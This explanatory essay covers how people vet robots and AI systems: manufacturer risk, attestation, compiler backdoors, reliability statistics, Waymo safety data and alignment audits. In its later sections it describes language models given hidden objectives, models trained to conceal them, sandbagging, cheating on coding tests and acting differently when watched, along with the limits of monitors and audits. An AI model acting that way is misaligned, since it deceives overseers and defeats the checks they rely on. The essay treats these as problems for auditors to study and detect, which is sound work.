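Vetting a robot's manufacturer matters because the manufacturer can send new software to every robot it has sold, even after a clean inspection. Its government may also be able to force it to cooperate, whatever its own intentions. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for instance, requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. If that happened, thousands of robots might misbehave at once, which is much worse than one hostile sender with one bomb. A foreign supplier could also stop sending spare parts, a risk unrelated to spying.

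These arguments are strongest for countries likely to use such powers against the United States, but the listing covers all foreign countries, so a robot from Germany needs the same exemption as one from China. Origin is also a poor guide to the intent behind American robots, since intruders can hijack them and their makers can hide what they record. If foreign humanoids pose an unacceptable risk, it is odd to let shops keep selling last year's models. The government probably allowed this because a sudden ban would have hurt importers and customers, but that means it is weighing the risk against the harm of a ban, as it would with an ordinary product.

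The listing also protects American robot makers from foreign competition. Economic security is among the government's stated reasons for it, and the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, welcomed it as a way to secure American supply chains. A country may have good reasons to want its own robot industry, but those reasons are not evidence of how any particular robot will behave inside a building.

The exemption process comes closer to vetting, because the Department of War has to examine a particular device. If officials check only ownership papers and factory addresses, they will learn little about the risks of surveillance or hijacking. To assess those risks, they would have to examine the robot's software and the data it sends out.

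### What the Unitree G1 sent to its maker

In 2025 the security researchers Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre examined the Unitree G1, a popular humanoid robot from a Chinese manufacturer. They reported in their paper, *Cybersecurity AI*, that the robot sent sensor data and information about the state of its software to outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. They argued that this violated the European Union's data protection law, which requires anyone collecting personal data to have a legal basis and to inform the people concerned.

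An office manager would want to know about this before letting a G1 into a meeting room. But no one can tell the purpose of the traffic from the traffic alone. Manufacturers collect data on batteries and joints to find faults, so a company whose robot sends it data every five minutes could want to spy or to schedule repairs. In either case, failing to tell the operator counts against the company's integrity.

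The researchers had a commercial interest. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security products for robots, and the paper recommends defences of the kind the company develops. This is a reason to be careful with the paper's language, such as calling the robot a Trojan horse. The commercial interest matters less for the measurement itself, because other researchers with a G1 can check it by monitoring the robot's network traffic. The researchers also called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot, which suggests that someone should examine competing robots too.

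In late September 2025, after press coverage of security flaws in its robots, Unitree said on LinkedIn that it had fixed most of the security and network problems users had found, and that updates would follow soon. Owners still have to find out whether the reports every five minutes have stopped.

### How a robot can prove which code it is running

The owner would first want to know that the robot is running the update. A guard has a similar problem with a robot at the door, since an intruder may have replaced its software. Remote attestation lets a machine prove to another computer which code it has loaded.

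The method uses a cryptographic hash function, H, which turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. If someone changes a single character in the file, the number changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same number. The hash of a program can therefore serve as its fingerprint, and engineers call it a measurement. A typical system works like this:

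1. The manufacturer of a security chip gives each chip a secret signing key that never leaves it, and issues a certificate that lets others recognise the chip's signatures. The robot's maker builds the chip into the robot.
2. When the robot starts, a small program in permanent memory measures the next program before running it. That program measures the one after it, and so on until everything has loaded.
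3. The chip adds each measurement to a running record, R, by calculating R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(code)), where ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a malicious program cannot erase the evidence that it was loaded.
4. The building's computer, which acts as the verifier, sends the robot a fresh random number.
5. The chip signs the record together with the random number. Because the number is new each time, the robot cannot get by with an old answer.
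6. The verifier checks the signature and compares the record with a reference value for the approved software.

If the values match, the robot loaded the approved code when it started. The guard does not have to understand any of this, because a specialist company could compare the values and show the guard only a green light. In the standard architecture that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, the verifier can be separate from the "relying party" that acts on the result.

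The green light has limits even as evidence about which code is running. An intruder who exploits a flaw after the robot has started may change the robot's behavior without changing the record, although some systems repeat the measurements while the machine is running. The computer scientist Bryan Parno pointed out in 2008 that a compromised machine can also pass the verifier's question to an uncompromised machine elsewhere and return that machine's answer. The guard therefore needs some assurance that the chip that signed the answer is inside the robot at the door.

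A bigger limitation is that the reference value normally comes from the robot's maker. A G1 with Unitree's official software could pass attestation and still report to its servers every five minutes, if that is what the official software does. Attestation can be good evidence that no intruder has replaced the code, but it is no evidence that the maker's code is benign.

The same applies to a system that has learned its behaviour. Its maker can include the file of learned parameters in the measurements, so the verifier can confirm that this robot runs the same trained model that auditors examined. Without that check, the auditors' findings might not apply to the robot at the door. But if the model learned to slip through closing doors, every exact copy will do so and still pass attestation.

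### Why reading the source code is not enough

An independent inspector could reduce the dependence on the maker by reading the robot's source code and publishing a reference value for the version that passed. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained why such an inspection can fail in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, "Reflections on Trusting Trust".

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates it into machine code, which the computer runs. A compiler's developers usually build each new version with the previous one. Thompson showed that instructions can remain in a compiler's machine code after someone deletes them from its source code.

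His harmless example was a character called the vertical tab, which has the number 11. Programmers write it as a special symbol. To make the compiler translate that symbol, a developer writes the number 11 into the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. The developer can then replace the number in the source with the symbol, because the new compiler translates it correctly. The number 11 no longer appears in the source, but every later version of the compiler will still produce it.

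Thompson then used the same trick for something harmful. He described a compiler that recognises the program that checks users' passwords and, while translating it, adds a secret password that always works. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so he added a second piece of code that recognises the compiler itself and inserts both pieces into the new version. After building this compiler once, he could delete both pieces from the source. The source of the compiler and the password program would then look clean, but anyone who rebuilt them with the existing compiler would get the secret password back.

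Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have attacked any program that handles other programs, and that these tricks become harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor.

A dishonest robot maker could use a doctored compiler to defeat the independent inspector. The inspector reads the source code and approves it, the maker compiles it with the doctored compiler, and the reference value for attestation comes from the resulting machine code. Every robot in the fleet then passes, because attestation measures the machine code and the inspector read only the source.

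*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (David A. Wheeler, 2005) proposed a way to detect code hidden in a compiler. An inspector builds the suspect compiler's source with a different compiler, preferably from an unrelated supplier. The result should do the same job as the suspect compiler, but it will not match it bit for bit because the two compilers produce different machine code. The inspector therefore uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no hidden code, and its output depends only on its input, this second build should match it exactly. Hidden code would show up as a difference.

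An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to escape detection. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it does not contain the same hidden addition.

Thompson's moral is therefore too strong if it means that nobody can check code written by someone else. But Wheeler's inspector still depends on a second compiler, a processor to run it and the companies that supplied them, and cannot inspect all of these. At some point the inspector has to accept that certain people and companies are probably honest, which is one reason to keep vetting them even when the software is open to inspection.

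Reading the source code is even less useful when a robot has learned its behaviour. The code may show how the model was trained and how the robot runs it, but the behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chose. An inspector could read every number and still not know what the robot will do when a door starts to close in front of it.

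## How much testing shows that a machine is reliable?

An inspector who cannot predict a robot's behaviour from its code can still watch it at many closing doors and count how often it slips through. Statisticians can use that count to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, but the limit falls more slowly with more tests than most people would guess.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a robot misbehaves with the same probability p at every door, and that what happens at one door does not affect the next. The chance that it behaves properly at n doors in a row is

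(1 − p)^n

A tester who has seen n successes and no failures wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

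p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on a machine's failure rate is about 3 ÷ n after n trials without a failure. A robot that has handled 1,000 doors without a failure could therefore still fail at up to 3 in 1,000, or about once a week if it meets 50 doors a day. To get the bound down to one in a million, the tester would need three million doors without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million doors in total.

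The 95% means that the method will set the bound too low in at most 5% of cases, not that the robot has a 95% probability of being safe. To get a probability for this particular robot, the tester would have to start from a prior opinion and apply Bayes' rule. Someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would get almost the same bound, but a guard with reason to suspect the maker would not.

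As with any reliability test, the bound applies only to conditions like those of the trials, including the kind of door.

### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode at the time.

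This was the most favourable case, since it allowed for no deaths at all and asked only whether the cars were as safe as people. Kalra and Paddock also calculated what it would take to answer harder questions:

| What the company wants to show | Miles needed, deaths | Miles needed, reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers (no failures seen) | 275 million | 3.9 million |
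| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second row follows from a formula. To measure a rate to within a fraction δ with 95% confidence, testers need to observe about (1.96 ÷ δ)² events. For δ = 0.2 that is 96 events, so they would have to wait until 96 people had died. The third row depends heavily on how safe the cars are. If they were only 5% safer than human drivers, the company would need 215 billion miles to show it.

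Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Their arithmetic is sound, but the figure of 12.5 years was based on a fleet of 100 cars. In December 2025, a contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers accepted the conclusion but asked, in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, why the fleet should be only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years rather than 400.

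### What driverless fleets have shown since

Waymo now has the largest published record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to RAND's minimum, which applies only if nobody has died.

At least two people have died in crashes that involved a Waymo. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). The crash killed someone in another car, which then bumped an empty Waymo. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after a passing car struck him and drove off (*Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*).

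Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but the figure for human drivers also includes blameless drivers, so a fair comparison has to count both crashes. With two fatal crashes, the upper bound is about 6.3 ÷ n, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, roughly twice the human rate that RAND used. The comparison is rough because the national rate measures deaths per mile, while the Waymo rate measures fatal crashes per mile. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

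The evidence is much better for injuries. Waymo compares the crashes it must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, with police records of human crashes in the same counties. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people never report. On this basis, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. It had three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58, a reduction of 95%.

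Waymo has driven far enough for its own injury rate to be precise, and this matters more than how its mileage compares with that of human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the three trillion miles Americans drive each year. But when a teacher compares a class of 20 with a whole country, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 20, and adding more pupils to the country's side hardly reduces it.

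A company's analysis of its own product still needs an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, published such a check in July 2026. Its researchers read the reports of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

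The gap varied a good deal between cities. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% lower, but it is for injury crashes over a longer period. Both figures may be right, so anyone quoting a percentage should say which crashes it covers.

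IIHS also found some evidence against the suspicion that driverless cars brake oddly and cause others to hit them. The full paper, *Rise of the machines*, reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often.

Some critics cited by Infobae argue that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the insurer Swiss Re, which found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for recent car models. This answers the objection about old cars but not the one about distracted drivers, since people also drive new cars while distracted.

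Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can work as public relations and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. More test mileage will not resolve this objection. The delivery robot that drove into a police operation in Arizona, for example, apparently hit nobody, so the incident would not have changed a crash rate.

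Writers also disagree about when the evidence is sufficient. Jonathan Slotkin argued in the New York Times that Waymo's results resemble those of a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment plainly works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) replied that it was too soon to trust the trend. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, is also unpersuaded, and thinks there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes. The evidence supports Slotkin on injuries, at least on the streets where Waymo operates, but the sceptics are still right to doubt it on deaths. Small numbers can also make Waymos look more dangerous than they are. Miller points out that the San Francisco crash, in which the Waymo was stopped at a red light, makes up a third of a statistical case that Waymos are more dangerous than New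 York's professional drivers.

These results also cover only Waymo, because other companies do not publish their driverless mileage and IIHS could not calculate rates for them. Waymo's total mileage combines many versions of its software, whereas the rule of three requires the same machine throughout. Waymo's cities have hardly any snow, and in May 2026 the company paused its freeway service to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

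### Simulation, proof and run-time monitoring

Most miles are uneventful, which is why road testing is so slow. In a simulator, testers can go straight to the dangerous moments. They divide the crash rate into parts,

crashes per mile = sum over all situations of (how often the situation arises per mile) × (chance of a crash when it does)

and measure the second factor in simulation. If a child runs out from behind a parked van once in 100,000 miles, 10,000 simulated children would replace a billion miles of driving. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. In the role of the driver who had started the crash, the software avoided every one. In the role of the other driver, it avoided 82%.

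The result is only as accurate as the simulation. Real children and drivers may react differently from simulated ones, and any error in the first factor carries over to the result. The sum also omits any situation that nobody thought of.

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof. Engineers write down a model of the machine and a precise requirement, called a specification, and prove that the model satisfies it in every case. For a delivery robot approaching someone who is standing still, the requirement might be

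v × t + v² ÷ (2a) < d

where v is the robot's speed, t is the delay before it brakes, a is how quickly it slows down and d is the distance to the person. The left side is the distance it needs to stop. The engineers prove that the robot starts with enough room, and that if it has enough room at one moment, every action its controller allows will leave it with enough room at the next. It follows that it always has enough, however many deliveries it makes.

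A mathematical proof can establish more than any amount of testing, but it applies only to a model of the machine and its surroundings. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, needs 1.05 metres to stop. On a wet floor that cuts its braking to a third, it needs 2.55 metres. If the engineers assumed a dry floor, the proof is still valid for their model, but the robot can still hit someone when the floor is wet.

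It can also be hard to say what to prove. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a British rule for overtaking, which is to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". Driving instructors teach this with examples, but a proof needs exact distances and speeds. For a system that learned to recognise people from camera images, a proof would need a definition of a person in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

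Chance and colleagues report that some researchers consider full proof before release unachievable for such complex systems, and recommend checking them while they run, which is called run-time monitoring. A small separate program checks the robot's next action against a rule, such as the stopping-distance formula, and applies the brakes if the action would break it. This monitor can be simple enough to prove correct, even though the learned part of the system may contain millions of numbers that nobody understands.

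A monitor also has weaknesses. Somebody still has to write the rule it enforces, and if it uses the same sensors as the robot, it will miss a glass wall when they do. It also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. Stopping is usually safe in a corridor but not on a level crossing, and a drone cannot safely switch off in mid-air.

### A safety case for a delivery robot

Each method leaves gaps, so engineers combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies can follow an industry standard, UL 4600, when writing safety cases for fully automated vehicles. Waymo uses a safety case to help decide whether its cars are ready for the road, and later checks that decision against the crash statistics.

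In this invented example, a short safety case for the robot in the lobby might begin with the claim that the robot is safe enough to carry orders to the sixth floor alone during office hours. The maker would then support this with narrower claims.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It will not injure anyone by hitting them. | A monitor brakes in time. If the sensors miss someone, the robot is too slow and light to injure them. | Proof of the braking rule; braking tests on wet and dry floors; measurements of impact force |
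| It will not block an escape route. | It pulls over when the fire alarm sounds. If it doesn't, one person can push it aside. | 300 alarm trials without a failure; push tests with the wheels locked |
| It will not enter rooms without permission. | It has learned to wait at doors. Rooms with confidential papers stay locked, whatever it does. | 3,000 trials at open and closing doors without a failure; records from the locks |
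| It poses no other serious danger. | The maker, the guards and the office staff each looked for dangers separately. | Their lists; reports from a month of escorted deliveries |

Setting the case out this way makes its weak points easier to find. By the rule of three, the 3,000 door trials show only that the robot wanders in at fewer than one door in 1,000. At 50 doors a day, that could still mean an unauthorised visit every 20 days. The trials alone are therefore not enough to show that confidential papers are safe, and that claim depends on the locks. The last claim is the weakest, because three groups of people may all overlook the same thing. The case also assumes that the robot contains lunch and runs the maker's software, which would have to be checked by a search and by attestation, respectively. Whoever has to accept the remaining risk must still decide whether it is acceptable.

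A safety case can also go badly wrong when the people writing it already believe the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for 30 years, and they used that record as a reason not to look for the fault.

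### How the US military tests autonomous weapons

A weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input has to work in conditions that its testers can barely reproduce. The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, set out its requirements for such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive is policy rather than law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

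The 2023 version requires developers to verify the hardware and software and to test the whole system under realistic conditions. They must show that the weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also stay within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Developers must make failures unlikely and limit the harm any failure would cause. If they change the system, they must test it again to confirm that the safety features still work.

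Senior US defence officials review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some types are exempt, including certain operator-supervised defences against sudden missile attacks on bases and ships. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no number of trials. This leaves much to officials' judgement, but a fixed number would be hard to defend because nobody can stage 3,000 independent battles. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, reviewed 45 studies of autonomous weapons and concluded that testing cannot fully assure their reliability, because their parts interact unpredictably and military operations bring unexpected situations. They also found that attempts to turn the laws of war into software had mostly failed. Testers cannot count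 violations of these laws unless someone states them precisely, which was also the problem with the overtaking rule.

### Failures that somebody chooses

All the statistics in this section are limited when a machine faces an adaptive adversary. The rule of three applies to failures that happen by chance, at a rate that stays the same after the trials end. Slips on a wet floor can meet those conditions, but a saboteur might wait until testing is over before causing a failure.

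Suppose an employee of the robot's maker has remote access to it and plans to send it into a board meeting to record it. The robot has made 10,000 deliveries without a fault, so the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000, but on the day of the meeting the chance that it goes where it should not is close to 100%.

A long clean record is good evidence against an ordinary fault, because a robot that fails each trial with probability p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n trials, which shrinks as n grows. But a robot controlled by a patient saboteur will pass every trial, just as a faultless robot would, so by Bayes' rule the record doesn't change the odds between the two. Testers can hire people to play the saboteur, and this often exposes weaknesses, but ten such attempts only test the robot against those ten people's ideas.

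A robot that has learned an unwanted goal can pass its tests and still misbehave later, even if nobody has sabotaged it. For example, if people stopped the robot during training whenever they saw it go through a door, it may have learned to wait when someone is watching and go through when nobody is. It can do this without recognising that it is being tested. If a tester stands beside the door, the robot will wait in 3,000 trials out of 3,000. The tester could use a hidden camera instead, but would first have to guess that the robot behaves differently when it is watched.

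## How do auditors test what an AI system is trying to do?

A robot that waits for permission and one that waits only while someone is watching would have behaved the same way in the door trials. Anyone inferring a machine's intent from its behaviour faces this problem, because any record of behaviour is consistent with more than one goal.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Suppose a delivery robot can reach the sixth floor in four minutes by the public lift, or in one minute through a staff door that is off limits. Training might have given it either of two goals, written here as points for it to maximise.

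| Goal | Public lift | Staff door |
|---|---|---|
| A: 10 points for delivering, minus 1 per minute, minus 100 for trespassing | 6 | −91 |
| B: 10 points for delivering, minus 1 per minute | 6 | 9 |

While the staff door is shut, the robot has to take the public lift whether it has goal A or goal B, so the guard couldn't tell which goal it has even after a year of deliveries. When someone props the door open, a robot with goal A still takes the lift, but a robot with goal B goes through the door.

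Computer scientists study this problem under the name of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer chooses a reward and the machine learns behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. The inverse problem is to start from the behaviour and recover the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards would make a given behaviour optimal. In the simplest case a machine moves between a limited number of states, and R lists the reward for being in each. The behaviour is optimal if, for every alternative action a,

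(P_π − P_a) × (I − γP_π)⁻¹ × R ≥ 0

P_π gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the machine behaves as observed, and P_a gives the same probabilities for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product of the last two factors is the value of each state, or the total reward the machine can expect from there on. The condition therefore requires that the observed action lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would.

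If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds for any behaviour, because every action is equally good. It still holds if every reward is doubled, and many reward functions that differ in more important ways satisfy it too. Ng and Russell had to add preferences of their own to choose among them, such as a preference for simple rewards. These preferences may be sensible, but they come from the analyst rather than the machine's behaviour.

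More data of the same kind does not settle which reward a machine is pursuing. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch pointed out in 2021 that the reward remains uncertain even for an observer with perfect information about the optimal behaviour. They also found that an observer can recover the reward, apart from a constant added to the reward in every state, by seeing the machine pursue it in sufficiently different environments. This result applies to machines that sometimes choose second-best actions, and do so more often when those actions are nearly as good.

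An auditor should therefore look for situations, such as a propped-open staff door, in which the suspected goals call for different actions. This works only if the auditor has thought of goal B and the robot's goal stays the same when the situation changes. The auditor must also allow for mistakes, since a robot that goes through the staff door may have misread the sign.

### Reading a goal from a robot's movements

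People often guess where someone is going after a step or two, and roboticists have tried to make robots' goals as easy to infer. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished legible motion from predictable motion. Motion is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly from the movement, and predictable if an observer who knows the goal sees the movement they expected.

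Their model assumes that the observer expects the robot to move efficiently. In simplified form, the probability that the robot is heading for goal G is

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(start) − V_G(now))

where V_G is the cost of the cheapest route from a given position to G, and ∝ means that the probabilities still have to be scaled to add up to 1. A goal becomes more likely as the robot gets closer to it.

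Suppose the lift is ahead on the left and the staff door ahead on the right, each five metres from the robot and six metres from each other. The guard thinks the robot is equally likely to be going to either, and cost is distance in metres. If the robot moves one metre straight towards the staff door, the formula gives a 69% chance that it is going there. If it moves one metre directly to the right instead, the chance is 77%, because it has moved away from the lift. This route is about half a metre longer but makes the robot's destination clearer to the guard.

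A guard who already knew the robot was going to the staff door would expect the straight line and might find the detour odd. Dragan and colleagues confirmed in experiments that legibility and predictability can conflict. Robohub's *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to* compares the legible detour to the exaggeration that Disney animators use. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that exaggerating the movement beyond a certain limit confused people and made them much less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

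Legible motion helps a guard tell where a robot is going, but not what it will do there. A robot that is clearly heading for the lift may be on its way to deliver lunch or to film the sixth floor. The designer also chooses how legible the robot is. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the method to deception, making a robot move so that the observer infers the wrong goal. The formula is therefore safest to use on robots whose designers have no reason to mislead anyone.

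### The steps of an alignment audit

Most alignment audits so far have examined large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can hold conversations, operate software and, in some robots, plan what to do. The assessments published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, include reports from early users, a review of training data and an automated behavioural audit.

In a behavioural audit, auditors talk to the model and give it simulated tasks. They might put it in charge of an imaginary delivery fleet, tell it that a customer is angry about a late order, and see whether it sends a robot through a private office. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, describes 2,300 sessions for each model, based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. A second AI model acts as the investigator. It can invent users and the results of actions,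 write the opening words of the tested model's reply, and go back and try a different approach. A third model then scores the behaviour on about 30 measures.

These sessions can show that a model will lie or exceed its permissions under certain pressures, and they cover more situations than people could test by hand. But they test only the kinds of scenario somebody thought of. A judge model trained on similar data may share the tested model's blind spots and excuse the same things. The tested model may also recognise the simulation as a test, which the next section covers.

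Auditors can also examine the training data and might find the cause of a harmful goal before it affects behaviour. If a log shows that the robot earned its highest scores on trips through closing doors, the auditor knows what to look for. However, a model can learn a behaviour from material that contains no examples of it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which an AI system had shown some unwanted behaviour. Once told that they were that system, the models behaved as the documents described. An auditor who searched only for examples of bad conduct would have missed the cause.

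Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If a model writes that it will send the robot through the private office because nobody is checking, the auditor learns something that the robot's route alone would not show. But a model can leave out what decided its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Reasoning that looks harmless is therefore weak evidence of good intentions, though a stated bad plan is still a good reason to investigate further.

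The last step is to look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a program that learns to write each list x as a sum of a few standard patterns,

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a pattern, or "feature", and each f is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features at any one moment. Researchers look at the passages where a feature is strong and give it a label. In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, a model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. An automated auditor restricted to conversation found the bias in one attempt out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder it saw features related to AI governance, asked the model about policy, and found the bias in eight attempts out of 16.

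An active feature shows that the model is representing a topic, not that it is pursuing a goal. For example, a feature labelled "deception" may be strongly active because the model is reading a detective story. Auditors can also intervene by adding a pattern to the model's activations, a technique called steering. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to steer models towards honesty, but the models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time on these confessions.

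### The search for a planted objective

To find out whether such methods work, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers. The hidden goal was to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's flaws, whether or not this made the answers better.

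The researchers invented 52 reward model flaws, including a preference for chocolate in recipes, and trained the model on made-up documents about them. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these flaws, and it began to exploit the others too, although it had only read about them. A collection of separate habits would not have spread this way. The objective of doing whatever the reward model scores highly predicted what the model did in new situations, so it counts as the model's intent in the sense used here. Finally, the researchers trained the model not to admit to this objective.

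Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read the replies, much as a customer would, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to provoke the behaviour.

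The result suggests that outside auditors need more access than a customer has, but comparing three teams with one cannot prove this, since the fourth team may have been less skilled or less lucky. Sheshadri and colleagues report further evidence from a similar game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025, in which auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

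The experiment was also easier than a real audit in some ways. The training data contained documents that openly described the flaws, while a goal that emerged by accident might leave no such evidence. The teams also knew there was something to find. They had no harmless model to examine, so the experiment could not measure how often they would raise a false alarm.

### How often automated auditors succeed

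Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat a search once they know the answer. In 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore gave the same model to an AI investigator. The investigator found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many separate investigations.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested automated auditors on a larger scale. They gave models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Some models learned the behaviour from documents about it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess by one of two methods, which made 56 combinations. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time. An attempt succeeded if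 any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many unfinished texts for the model to complete | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation, plus many replies with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Conversation, plus reports from a standard set of simulated scenarios | 30.9% |
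| Conversation, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three best tools, another AI model wrote the many different prompts. Having the model being tested write the user's messages worked well on the models that flattered Anthropic's staff. They tended to invent users who worked at Anthropic, so the investigator learned whom to impersonate.

The reports on simulated scenarios made the investigator slightly worse overall because it relied on them and explored less on its own. Extra evidence also didn't help when the investigator could not interpret it. In one case, the model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on programming problems by writing code that gave the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of such problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

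The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. With the easiest combination of training methods, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts, averaged over the tools. With the hardest, in which models learned from example conversations and were trained more strongly not to confess, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. Nobody knows which combination most resembles a goal a model learns by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than naturally occurring ones.

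There is no reported false-alarm rate, and the main measure could not provide one because the investigator had to submit ten guesses whatever it found. On a harmless model, all ten would have been false accusations, whereas a real auditor has to be able to conclude that nothing is wrong.

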